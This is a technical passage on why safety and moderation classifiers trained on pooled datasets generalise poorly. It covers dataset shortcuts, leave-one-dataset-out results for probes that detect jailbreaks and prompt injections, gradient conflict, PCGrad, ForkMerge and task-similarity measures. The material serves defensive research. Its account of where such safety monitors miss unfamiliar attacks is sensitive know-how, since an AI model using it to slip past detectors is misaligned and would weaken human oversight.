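OpenAI's classifier had separate heads but still learned to recognise its sources. In manual tests, the model gave high hate scores to texts containing "#". Markov and colleagues think this happened because many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets made up entirely of short tweets. The symbol had become a source shortcut, a feature that reveals an example's dataset and that the classifier uses in place of evidence of harm.

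An invented example shows how this can happen even if every label is correct. Suppose a team pools 10,000 tweets, 60% of them hateful, with 90,000 other texts, 2% of them hateful. The symbol "#" appears in half of the tweets and 1% of the other texts, and is unrelated to hate within each source. In the pool, however, 51% of texts with the symbol are hateful, compared with 5% of texts without it. The symbol therefore helps predict hate on any test set with the same mixture, but not on traffic from a single source.

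OpenAI checked for irrelevant clues with a program that removed tokens from flagged training texts until the model's score dropped below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, and about 97% of what remained was unsafe wording. That is reassuring about most predictions, but only hand testing revealed the "#" problem. OpenAI responded by adding synthetic examples and changing the mix of text types from academic sources.

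### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a pooled classifier's score depends on having seen the test source during training. He trained linear probes on a language model's activations to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads), using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts in total. After he merged two very similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of those 11 datasets also identifies the label.

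A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes texts to both training and testing. Fomin then trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset (leave-one-dataset-out evaluation). The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the chance that a random benign text outscored a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other language models, the gap between the two evaluations was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

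Datasets with only one label don't explain the whole gap. Across five datasets that contain both malicious and benign texts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the probe had not trained on the dataset being tested. The losses also varied a lot. The probe caught 91% of the requests in one dataset of direct harmful requests and 43% in another.

Leaving out a dataset can remove useful training examples as well as shortcuts. Nearly all the attempts to extract a password came from one dataset, so a probe trained without it had very few examples of that attack. The 0.912 figure also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and it could be somewhat lower because their scales may not match. It is still a better guide to performance on unfamiliar traffic than 0.996.

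Mo and colleagues relabelled all their sources under one policy and still found a similar drop, so conflicting definitions are a less likely cause. For the classifier Qwen3Guard-8B, F1 pooled over the harm categories was 71.8 on new texts from the training sources and 23.1 on the two datasets kept out of training. For Llama Guard 3, it fell from 70.4 to 46.4.

Neither result measures negative transfer, because there is no target-only baseline. One of Fomin's comparisons comes closer. His probe caught 9.9 percentage points more of the attacks in the LLMail dataset when he left LLMail and two related datasets of hidden instructions out of training than when he left out only LLMail. Training on the two related datasets had therefore made the probe worse at catching LLMail's attacks. But every LLMail text is malicious, so a probe could also catch more of them by flagging more text of every kind.

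### Which features depend on one source

To find features that might be shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's activations into many features, ideally with one concept each. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's coefficient retention is

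$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.8 without dataset A and 0.2 without dataset B. Its retention is 0.2/2.0, or 0.1, so 90% of its weight depends on dataset B. A negative retention means that leaving out some dataset reverses the feature's meaning. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights met this definition. The share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. A feature may have low retention because it is a quirk of one dataset or because it is a real sign of an attack that only that dataset contains. Six of the shortcut features depended on the password dataset, so some of them may be good evidence.

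A classifier trained to identify the source dataset from these features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. This shows that shortcuts were available, but not that they caused the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, the average AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, and he explicitly declines to claim that they were the cause.

Fomin also tried seven fixes, none of which came close to closing the gap. Weighting datasets by the inverse of their size lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.0 point, and a gentler version lowered it by 0.5. Balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8 points, and balancing the classes made almost no difference. A form of domain-adversarial training raised it by 0.4 points, but he found no settings that were both better overall and stable from run to run. Zeroing the shortcut features in a different model,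 Gemma-3-27B, raised it by 0.7 points.

The most informative failure came from removing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised the detection rate by 21 points for LLMail's attacks but lowered it by 34 points for those in another dataset, InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify an attack, which is unsurprising when each dataset specialises in one kind of attack. A method that erases all traces of the source will therefore probably erase useful evidence too.

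### Target data that contain only some of the classes

Adding data from the target's own source can also create a shortcut. Banatt, Rajendran and Packer (2023), in *Target Domain Data induces Negative Transfer in Mixed Domain Training*, showed this with handwritten digits coloured red or green. A network trained only on red digits from 5 to 9 recognised green digits from 5 to 9 with 97.2% accuracy. When the researchers added green digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, that accuracy fell to zero. The only green digits the network had seen were 0 to 4, so it classified every green 5 to 9 as one of those, even though it could still tell the shapes apart in red.

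The researchers repeated the experiment with realistic images. In one collection, the same seven kinds of object appear as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained a classifier on four of the kinds in one style (the borrowed style) and tested it on the same four in another (the target style). They did this with and without training images of the other three kinds in the target style. Adding those images lowered accuracy for all 12 pairs of styles. The drop ranged from 4 points, when the borrowed style was photos and the target was cartoons, to 69 points, when the borrowed style was paintings and the target was sketches. In a second collection, of four photo datasets, accuracy fell for 11 of 12 pairs and rose for one, from 82.4% to 87.5%.

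The effect seems to have come from the target style itself. When the target was paintings and the researchers added the three missing kinds of object in a different style, accuracy mostly stayed close to what it had been without them.

A safety team can easily end up in a similar position, because its own traffic supplies plenty of harmless texts but few harmful ones. At OpenAI's rate of 0.04%, a sample of 5,000 prompts would contain about two cases of self-harm. If the team takes nearly all its positive examples from public forums and its negatives from its own traffic, the classifier can learn that anything resembling the team's traffic is safe. It would then miss self-harm in the texts it has to monitor. This prediction extrapolates from small image networks, and Banatt and colleagues did not test text or very large models.

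Adding target images of the missing classes worked best in these experiments. The loss began to shrink once the added images amounted to roughly 5–20% of the number of borrowed images, but by then the borrowed images were also helping less. Training methods designed for several sources did not remove the problem. The best of them, GroupDRO, concentrates on the group on which the model performs worst. It cut the loss for borrowed paintings and target sketches from 75 points to 23 in that set of runs, but it requires a source label for each image.

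A moderation team needs more harmful examples from its own traffic, and OpenAI's experience suggests a practical way to find them. Its annotators labelled a mix of random texts, texts the current model scored as harmful, and texts it classified with low confidence. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the texts chosen this way and 0.09% of purely random ones, or about 37 cases instead of two in 2,000 labelled texts.

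### Newer production records

OpenAI has since replaced the 2022 system with a model that builds on GPT-4o, accepts images and covers more kinds of harm (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*). In its 2026 information sheet, OpenAI describes a similar cycle of production data, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples, but it gives no results by data source. Its only figures on the effect of adding data are the 2022 ones for hate.

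The gaming platform Roblox has published more about how it combines sources. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on over 384,000 examples from three public datasets and Roblox's own synthetic data. The researchers kept each dataset's original labels and treated every category as a separate task, rather than merging everything under one list of harms. If the model uses the definitions it receives, this avoids teaching it that two datasets mean the same thing by "hate". Roblox's own test set is too small to reveal damage to individual categories. Of its 2,872 examples, only 23 involve self-harm, and seven categories have five or fewer.

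Alibaba's Qwen team faced the same conflict between datasets and added a third label to handle it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team split its 1.19 million training examples in half and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half. Each pair then classified the other half, and the team labeled a text "controversial" if the two models classified it differently. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

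Which mode is better depends heavily on whose labels the model is scored against. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it had 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. With a single mode throughout, the average would be about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier. An operator with its own labelled examples can test which mode suits its policy, but for an operator without them, the 90.0 is too optimistic.

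## What conflicting gradients do and do not show

Gradients conflict when two tasks push the shared parameters in opposite directions. This conflict is a common explanation for negative transfer, but it predicts negative transfer poorly in most of the experiments that tested it. If it were a better predictor, it would be a useful warning sign, because a team can measure it while training a pooled model, without a target-only run for comparison.

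### The angle between two gradients

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. The cosine between a target gradient $g_T$ and a borrowed gradient $g_B$ is

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_T \cdot g_B}{\|g_T\|\,\|g_B\|}.$$

The cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients is 1 when the tasks push the model's parameters in the same direction, 0 when the gradients are perpendicular, and −1 when the tasks push in opposite directions. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative.

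Take an invented model with two parameters, where $g_T = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.5, 1)$. The cosine is $-0.5/1.118$, or about −0.45, so the gradients conflict. If the borrowed task has weight $\lambda$ and the step size is $\eta$, pooled training moves the parameters by $-\eta(1 - 0.5\lambda,\ \lambda)$. For a small step, the target loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,(1 - 0.5\lambda).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the target loss still falls, but half as fast as with target data alone. It rises only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2. The borrowed loss falls whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4, so any weight between 0.4 and 2 lowers both losses despite the conflict. But if the self-harm team concatenated its two datasets, $\lambda$ would be 20, and each step would raise the target loss nine times as much as a target-only step would lower it.

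This calculation ignores curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose the target loss has curvature $c$ in every direction and the step size is 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the target loss changes by about $-0.05 + 0.00625c$, so the step raises the target loss once $c$ exceeds 8, compared with 20 for a target-only step.

### How PCGrad removes the conflict

Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved, not that conflict is harmful on its own. Under those conditions, the larger gradient dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less and harm the other task more than one would estimate from the gradients alone.

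Their remedy is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When the cosine is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_T' = g_T - \frac{g_T \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B,$$

and likewise for $g_B$. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. In the example, $g_T'$ is (0.8, 0.4) and $g_B'$ is (0, 1), which add up to (0.8, 1.4). A small step now lowers the target loss by $0.8\eta$ instead of $0.5\eta$, and the borrowed loss by $1.0\eta$ instead of $0.75\eta$.

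Some of that improvement comes from taking a longer step, since the new step is 44% longer than the original sum, (0.5, 1). Per unit of distance, the target loss falls about 11% faster than before and the borrowed loss about 8% more slowly. The new step equals $1.5g_T + 1.4g_B$, so with two tasks PCGrad amounts to reweighting the tasks at every step.

Yu and colleagues prove that a PCGrad step gives a lower combined loss than an ordinary step if the gradients conflict enough relative to their difference in size, the curvature is high enough, and the step size is large enough. At a cosine of −0.45, the first condition requires one gradient to be at least 4.2 times as long as the other. The two gradients in the example are nearly equal in length, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a benefit there.

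PCGrad performed well in the experiments. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset split into 20 tasks, a shared network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a more elaborate shared network raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. In simulated robot manipulation, PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50, while ordinary joint training failed to learn half of the tasks in either set. Separate agents for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger.

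An ablation suggests that PCGrad's change of direction matters. Using the new direction with the original step length worked much better than keeping the original direction and changing only the length, although neither version matched the full method. *FairBranch* (Roy, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) goes further than Yu and colleagues by describing conflicting gradients as the root cause of negative transfer.

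### Comparing conflict with transfer gain

Most of PCGrad's justification concerns how quickly training reduces the loss. A safety team cares about performance on new texts. Jiang and colleagues tested whether gradient conflict predicts performance on new data, using images. They trained a classifier on one target style, either paintings or quick drawings, and then took one extra training step that included borrowed images in other styles. They repeated this with many batches and several weights, and compared each batch's gradient cosine with the change in performance on target validation images.

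Gradient conflict correlated only weakly with the loss in performance, which was sometimes larger when the gradients agreed. But this is limited evidence about strong conflict, because most of the cosine similarities between gradients were close to zero and very negative ones were rare. It is also hard to infer the cumulative effect of thousands of training steps from a single step.

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024), Mueller, Dredze and Andrews followed whole training runs instead. They chose three target tasks from CIFAR-100 and trained each alongside different sets of other tasks, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks in total. More gradient conflict was associated with worse optimisation, including solutions where a small change to the parameters raised the loss sharply. But gradient conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For one target, recognising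 types of fish, the set of tasks with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

Their measure compares the target task's gradient with the sum of all the tasks' gradients, including the target's own. If all the gradients were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the target gradient and the sum would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with 20. A low value may therefore reflect a larger number of tasks, and so more data, even if no two tasks' gradients oppose each other.

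In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022), the same researchers had already fine-tuned small versions of the T5 language model on two collections of about nine language tasks each. By default, a short label in the prompt identified the task. When they removed the labels, the gradients conflicted slightly less toward the end of training, yet the score on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, fell from 68.5 to 51.0. A model that can't tell which task it is doing can therefore have gradients that conflict less and still perform much worse. Differences in gradient size rarely predicted negative transfer well either.

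### Why conflict can help and agreement can hurt

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting gradient can work as regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Weight decay, for example, penalises large parameters. Its gradient often opposes the target gradient and slows the fall in training loss, but weight decay can improve performance on new data. When the researchers replaced the borrowed task with this kind of penalty, they again found little relationship between the cosine and the transfer gain.

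Suppose one of the self-harm team's 1,000 target texts has the wrong label. Late in training, the target gradient may mostly push the model to memorise that text, and a borrowed gradient that opposes the push would protect the classifier. Now suppose most of the team's self-harm examples happen to be gory. Both datasets then teach the model to treat gore as evidence, so their gradients agree and the training loss falls quickly, but the classifier flags the hospital report. Nobody has tested these two cases on harm data, but they show why a cosine computed on training texts can't distinguish a useful rule from a shortcut that works on both datasets.

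Mueller and colleagues found further evidence that poor fitting isn't the main problem. They trained a clothing classifier together with a second task that had randomly shuffled labels. At the same training loss, the pooled model was less accurate on test images than the target-only model. This gap appeared early in training, when the loss was still over 1,000 times its final value. An optimiser that only reduces the training loss faster wouldn't close it.

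Jiang and colleagues' other explanation is distribution shift. Pooling with weight $\lambda$ is like drawing a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the training examples from the borrowed dataset. A little borrowed data may make the training mixture more like the target test data, while more may make it less so. They estimated the mismatch as

$$1 - \text{average confidence in the model's top answer on target test data}.$$

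The estimate fits the transfer gains described in the theory section. As $\lambda$ increased, the mismatch fell and then rose when the target was paintings, and rose throughout when the target was quick drawings.

This estimate is attractive because it needs no target labels beyond those used in training. But the images in this experiment had the same categories in every style, so labels never conflicted between sources. The estimate can fail badly when they do. In example A from the theory section, 200 borrowed texts bring the pooled rate to 50%, which gives a mismatch of 0.50. With 4,000 borrowed texts, the model predicts about 69% and the mismatch falls to 0.31, even though the model is now more confident in an answer that is wrong for 90% of these texts.

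### ForkMerge

Since neither explanation says in advance which weight will work, Jiang and colleagues built a method that keeps checking. ForkMerge makes two copies of the model. It trains one on target data alone and the other on target and borrowed data for a fixed number of steps. It then blends their parameters as

$$(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{target-only}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{pooled}},$$

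tries values of $\lambda$ such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and keeps the blend that performs best on target validation data. Both copies restart from that blend, and the cycle repeats.

For one step of ordinary gradient descent, the blend equals $\theta - \eta(g_T + \lambda g_B)$, the same result as training with weight $\lambda$. Over many steps the two match only approximately, but the longer interval gives a less noisy estimate of whether the borrowed data helped. If the borrowed data made the classifier worse at every weight, ForkMerge can set $\lambda = 0$ and discard that round's pooled update.

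The table gives accuracy on the image styles that Jiang and colleagues used. In each column, the named style is the target and the other five styles supply the borrowed data.

| Training | Clip art | Paintings | Quick drawings | Average over six styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 77.6 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Pooled, equal weights | 78.0 | 67.2 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| Pooled, PCGrad | 78.3 | 68.2 | 50.4 | 63.3 |
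| Pooled, then fine-tuned on the target | 78.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| ForkMerge | 79.9 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 71.1 |

PCGrad barely changed the result of pooling. On quick drawings, PCGrad and equal weighting fell equally far below target-only accuracy, so removing gradient conflict didn't remove the cause of the damage. Fine-tuning on the target afterwards brought every style back to at least its target-only accuracy, as one would expect if the borrowed data had left the model fitted to the wrong mixture.

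ForkMerge's advantage depends on having a good validation set. Jiang and colleagues used half of a large test set as theirs. If the self-harm team had only 20 violating texts in its validation set, each text would change recall by 5 percentage points, and repeatedly choosing a blend could mean fitting noise. ForkMerge would also accept overflow if the validation set contained no permitted gore.

### Fixed weights do about as well as editing gradients

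If PCGrad is a way of changing task weights during training, choosing good weights at the start might work just as well. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues compared fixed weights with PCGrad and four similar methods. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. This showed the best available trade-offs between the two languages, and none of the five methods improved on them. PCGrad and most of the others implicitly assigned weights that hardly changed during training.

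Pairing French with Romanian is closer to the self-harm team's situation, because there were 41 million French examples and only 610,000 Romanian ones. A fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results for both languages. The gradient-editing methods ended up near equal weights and did significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues also explain why earlier papers reported larger gains. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of those three rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better because its baseline got a poor learning rate, and repeated runs won't reveal the mistake. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same computation to train a larger model improved results in both languages.

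*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. Kurin and colleagues gave every task equal weight and added standard regularisation, such as stopping training early. No gradient-editing method consistently did better on popular image and robot-control benchmarks. They argue that these methods may help partly by acting as regularisers, which fits Jiang and colleagues' account. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, raises a further doubt about PCGrad. PCGrad works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which the paper takes as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right.

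None of this shows that pooling is safe. Xin's and Kurin's teams mainly compared ways of training on several tasks at once, rather than comparing pooled training with target-only training. Equal weights also did very badly in the table above. A team that pools data should therefore try several weights, including zero, before it considers editing gradients. In one of Jiang and colleagues' other image experiments, a tuned fixed weight gave an error rate of 13.8%, compared with 13.1% for ForkMerge.

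### Negative transfer with perpendicular gradients

Conflict isn't necessary for negative transfer either. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained one network to predict several properties of alloys, with 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity and only 800 of hardness. Joint training lowered the $R^2$ for hardness, the share of variation that the model explains, from 0.832 to 0.694. Yet the average cosine between the resistivity and hardness gradients was −0.0002. (The paper's abstract gives angles of 66–75° and calls them misaligned, but such angles would mean positive cosines of about 0.26 to 0.41.)

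The amount of borrowed data seems to have mattered much more. A jointly trained model scored 0.830 on hardness with 1,000 resistivity samples, 0.866 with 5,000, and 0.668 with all of them. This matches the rise and fall described in the theory section, though with so few hardness samples the rise could be chance.

Curvature can make a borrowed gradient harmful even when it is perpendicular to the target gradient (a cosine of zero). Suppose both gradients have length 1, the step size is 0.01 and the target loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. If the borrowed gradient has a weight of 1, a step lowers the target loss by 0.0099. Raising the weight to 20 moves the parameters so far in the borrowed direction that the target loss rises by about 0.01.

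Kang's result with milder task weights is harder to explain. PCGrad raised the hardness score from 0.761 to 0.855 in that setup, which Kang takes as proof that the gradients conflicted. But if the cosines at individual steps were as close to zero as the average, PCGrad would have had almost nothing to remove. PCGrad also lowered the resistivity score from 0.874 to 0.852, so it may have helped by shifting the balance toward hardness.

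### Gradients computed on different texts

Few alloys in that study had measurements of both properties, so the two gradients came from mostly different samples. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that the cosine between such gradients is uninformative. Their tasks each predict one property of a molecule, such as a drug's side effect. In a dataset of 1,427 drugs, each labeled for all 27 side effects, the gradient cosine for a pair of tasks correlated strongly with how often their labels agreed ($r = 0.94$).

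They then hid labels so that the tasks shared fewer and fewer drugs. They defined overlap as the number of examples labelled for both tasks divided by the number labelled for either. The correlation stayed above 0.65 when overlap was above 40%, but was under 0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from zero when overlap was below 30%.

The same paper contains the best evidence that gradients can predict transfer. Across pairs of tasks, the cosine had a correlation of 0.71 with the benefit of joint training. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. The dividing line was therefore slightly above zero, so looking only for negative cosines would have missed some harmful pairs.

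The 30% and 40% thresholds are less secure. The overlap test used only molecular data and compared cosines with label correlations rather than transfer gain. In another dataset, the correlation was still 0.67 even though overlap averaged about 20%. Zhang and Cheng attribute this to the pairs with high overlap. They also claim to prove that gradients from separate samples carry no information about how two tasks relate. That claim is too strong, because two large random halves of one dataset share no examples but would give nearly the same average gradient.

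The more serious problem for harm datasets is that the texts and the policies differ at the same time, so the cosine similarity between gradients can't by itself show whether the policies conflict. The self-harm and graphic violence datasets, for example, share no texts. A low cosine could mean that their policies conflict, or only that one dataset contains news reports and the other private messages, and a high cosine could come from a similar writing style.

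The team could fix this by labelling one sample of texts under both policies and computing both gradients on that sample. But for a classifier with a single output, the result would mostly repeat what the labels already show. If $z$ is the model's raw score for a text, before it becomes a probability $f$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$(f - y)\,\nabla_\theta z.$$

Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the gradient points in opposite directions for labels $y = 1$ and $y = 0$. On any one text, the cosine between the two policies' gradients is therefore 1 if their labels agree and −1 if they disagree. Counting label disagreements is simpler and doesn't require a model. With separate heads or prompts, the gradients could provide information that this count doesn't, because the model can learn different answers for the two policies.

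None of the studies cited here measured gradient conflict between harm categories. The guardrail collection that Mo and colleagues relabelled would suit such an experiment, since every text in it is labelled under the same 15 categories. It would have to compare the cosine similarity between each pair of categories' gradients with the transfer gain after full training, and include pairs whose policies conflict on the same texts.

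## Measures of similarity between tasks

A team with a single dataset to borrow can measure transfer gain with two training runs, so it doesn't need to predict it. Prediction is more useful when there are many candidates, since twenty related datasets can be combined in more than a million ways. Gradient cosine has a poor record of identifying good combinations. Researchers have tried other measures, which range from a quick comparison of the texts to dozens of training runs.

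### Comparing the texts

The cheapest measures need no target labels. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, turns each text into a list of numbers $x$. In its simplest form, it is the squared distance between the averages of the two datasets:

$$\left\| \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i} x_{S,i} - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j} x_{T,j} \right\|^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that this score may fail when the two datasets follow different labelling rules, because the formula doesn't use the labels.

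Another method is to train a classifier to tell which dataset a text came from. If its error rate on new texts is $\varepsilon$, researchers often report the distance $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it is always right. For the self-harm team, the distance would probably be close to 2 because news reports look very different from private messages. A large distance wouldn't show whether the reports are useful, because features that identify a dataset can also be evidence of harm, as Fomin's experiments suggested.

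Text similarity was a poor predictor of improvement in a large set of fine-tuning experiments on language models. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compared each training dataset with each evaluation task using BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings. The correlation between similarity and improvement was 0.112 and not statistically significant.

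### Task embeddings

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, tested two ways of summarising a whole dataset as one list of numbers. Their text embedding is the average of BERT's internal representations of the texts. Their task embedding also uses the labels. They fine-tuned BERT on the task, dropped the final layer, and computed for each remaining parameter $\theta_k$

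$$F_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2.$$

A large $F_k$ means the task is sensitive to small changes in parameter $k$. Two tasks count as similar if the cosine between their embeddings is high. The method requires one fine-tuning run per task, including the target.

Vu and colleagues tested the methods on 33 language tasks. For every pair, they fine-tuned BERT on one task and then on the other to find the best source for each target. They then checked where each method had ranked that source. The table gives the best source's average rank among 10 sources of the same type as the target, when the target had about 1,000 training examples and the sources had their full training sets. A perfect method would give an average rank of 1, and random ranking would give 5.5.

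| Ranking method | Classification and regression | Question answering | Labelling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the source dataset | 3.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Text embedding | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Task embedding | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Both embeddings | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The first column is the most relevant to safety classifiers, and there the embeddings were only slightly better than picking the biggest dataset. They improved the ranking as a whole by more. But a team can't tell from a ranking whether even the top source would help, and these results are for training on one task after another, which is less disruptive than pooling. How well task embeddings work may also depend on the field. On molecular data, Zhang and Cheng found that Task2Vec, the method that Vu and colleagues adapted, had a correlation of about zero with how closely tasks were related.

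A more basic problem in choosing data for a classifier with one output is that task embeddings can't distinguish a policy from its reverse. A model could learn the exact reverse of the self-harm policy, flagging what it allows and allowing what it flags, by keeping the same features and flipping the sign of its final layer. The gradients for all the earlier parameters, and therefore the task embeddings, would be identical, making the two tasks look like a perfect match. That is reasonable if each task has its own head, since both need the same features. But pooling their labels under one output would badly damage the classifier, because the labels contradict each other.

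### Look-ahead affinity

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, used a more direct measure. They trained all the tasks together, with a head for each. At regular intervals, they took a trial step on the shared parameters using task $i$'s gradient alone and checked what happened to the loss on task $j$:

$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after the step on task } i)}{L_j(\text{before the step})}.$$

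Suppose the self-harm loss is 0.50 and a training step on graphic violence lowers it to 0.49. The affinity of violence onto self-harm is then $1 - 0.49/0.50 = 0.02$. If the loss had risen to 0.51, the affinity would be −0.02. If the violence loss is 0.25 and a step on self-harm lowers it to 0.24, the affinity of self-harm onto violence is 0.04. The final score is the average of such values over training.

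For a small step of size $\eta$, the affinity is approximately $\eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)/L_j$. The product $g_i \cdot g_j$ is the same in both directions, so the two affinities can differ in size but must have the same sign unless the step is large enough for curvature to matter. Look-ahead affinity is therefore close to a rescaled gradient cosine and probably has many of the same weaknesses.

The affinity measure still worked fairly well on images. Fifty and colleagues used it to split nine facial attributes into groups and trained one network per group. These networks were more accurate than those from random groups or groups based on gradient cosine. On five tasks about indoor scenes, groups based on affinity gave a test loss 10% lower than training all the tasks together and 1.5% lower than training each alone, but groups based on gradient cosine did equally well. The method requires one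 pooled training run plus the trial steps, and measuring affinity at every tenth step worked as well as measuring it at every step.

Choosing the best single partner for each facial attribute was harder. The method found the best partner for two of the nine attributes, did no better than chance on one, and picked the worst partner for another. In that last case, the affinities were nearly equal, so a team should distrust the ranking when the affinities are close.

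Every image in these experiments had labels for all the tasks, but the self-harm team's two datasets share no texts, so for them look-ahead affinity is as hard to interpret as gradient cosine.

### Affinity changes with the model and the data

Even a perfect measurement of one pair of tasks might not apply to a different model. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a network on every combination of five image tasks, then repeated this with a larger network and with less data. The table shows results for two of the tasks, labelling the objects in a scene and estimating how far away each point is. Each number compares joint training with a separate network that used half as much computation, so it isn't exactly a transfer gain.

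| Network | Training images | Effect on object labelling | Effect on distance estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.9 million | +4.2% | −5.4% |
| Large | 3.9 million | +1.7% | +3.0% |
| Large | 200,000 | −12.6% | +1.9% |

In the first row, adding distance estimation improved object labelling, but adding object labelling made distance estimation worse. With the larger network and less data, both effects were reversed. Over all pairs, the correlation between the results for the small and large networks was only 0.08. A similarity score that is the same in both directions can't represent the first or third row, and a score computed from the data alone can't explain why the first two rows differ.

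The smaller dataset also made joint training harmful for most pairs of tasks, although in theory borrowing should help most when target data are scarce. The theory may still hold, because Standley and colleagues cut the borrowed data along with the target data. More surprisingly, the two tasks concerning three-dimensional shape were not an especially good match.

Fifty and colleagues found a milder version of the same instability. They trained all 511 combinations of their nine attributes under several settings. Halving the batch size or doubling the learning rate changed which groups were best, and using the groups that were best under a different setting lowered accuracy by between 0.25% and 3.2%.

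### Surrogate models

If the answer depends on the model and the data, a team can measure transfer with its own setup on a sample of combinations and predict the rest. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, did this with a simple regression. They drew random sets of source tasks, all of the same size, and trained a model on each set together with the target task. They then gave each source a score $\theta_i$ so that the scores in a set $S$ add up to roughly the target loss:

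$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i.$$

Suppose the self-harm team has four candidate categories and measures these losses on its validation texts:

- violence and harassment: 0.50
- violence and drugs: 0.54
- harassment and drugs: 0.40
- harassment and hate speech: 0.38

The fitted scores are 0.32 for violence, 0.18 for harassment, 0.22 for drugs and 0.20 for hate speech. By adding these scores, the team can predict a loss of 0.52 for violence with hate speech and 0.42 for drugs with hate speech, without training on either pair. If training on the target alone gives a loss of 0.45, the first pair should raise the loss and the second should lower it.

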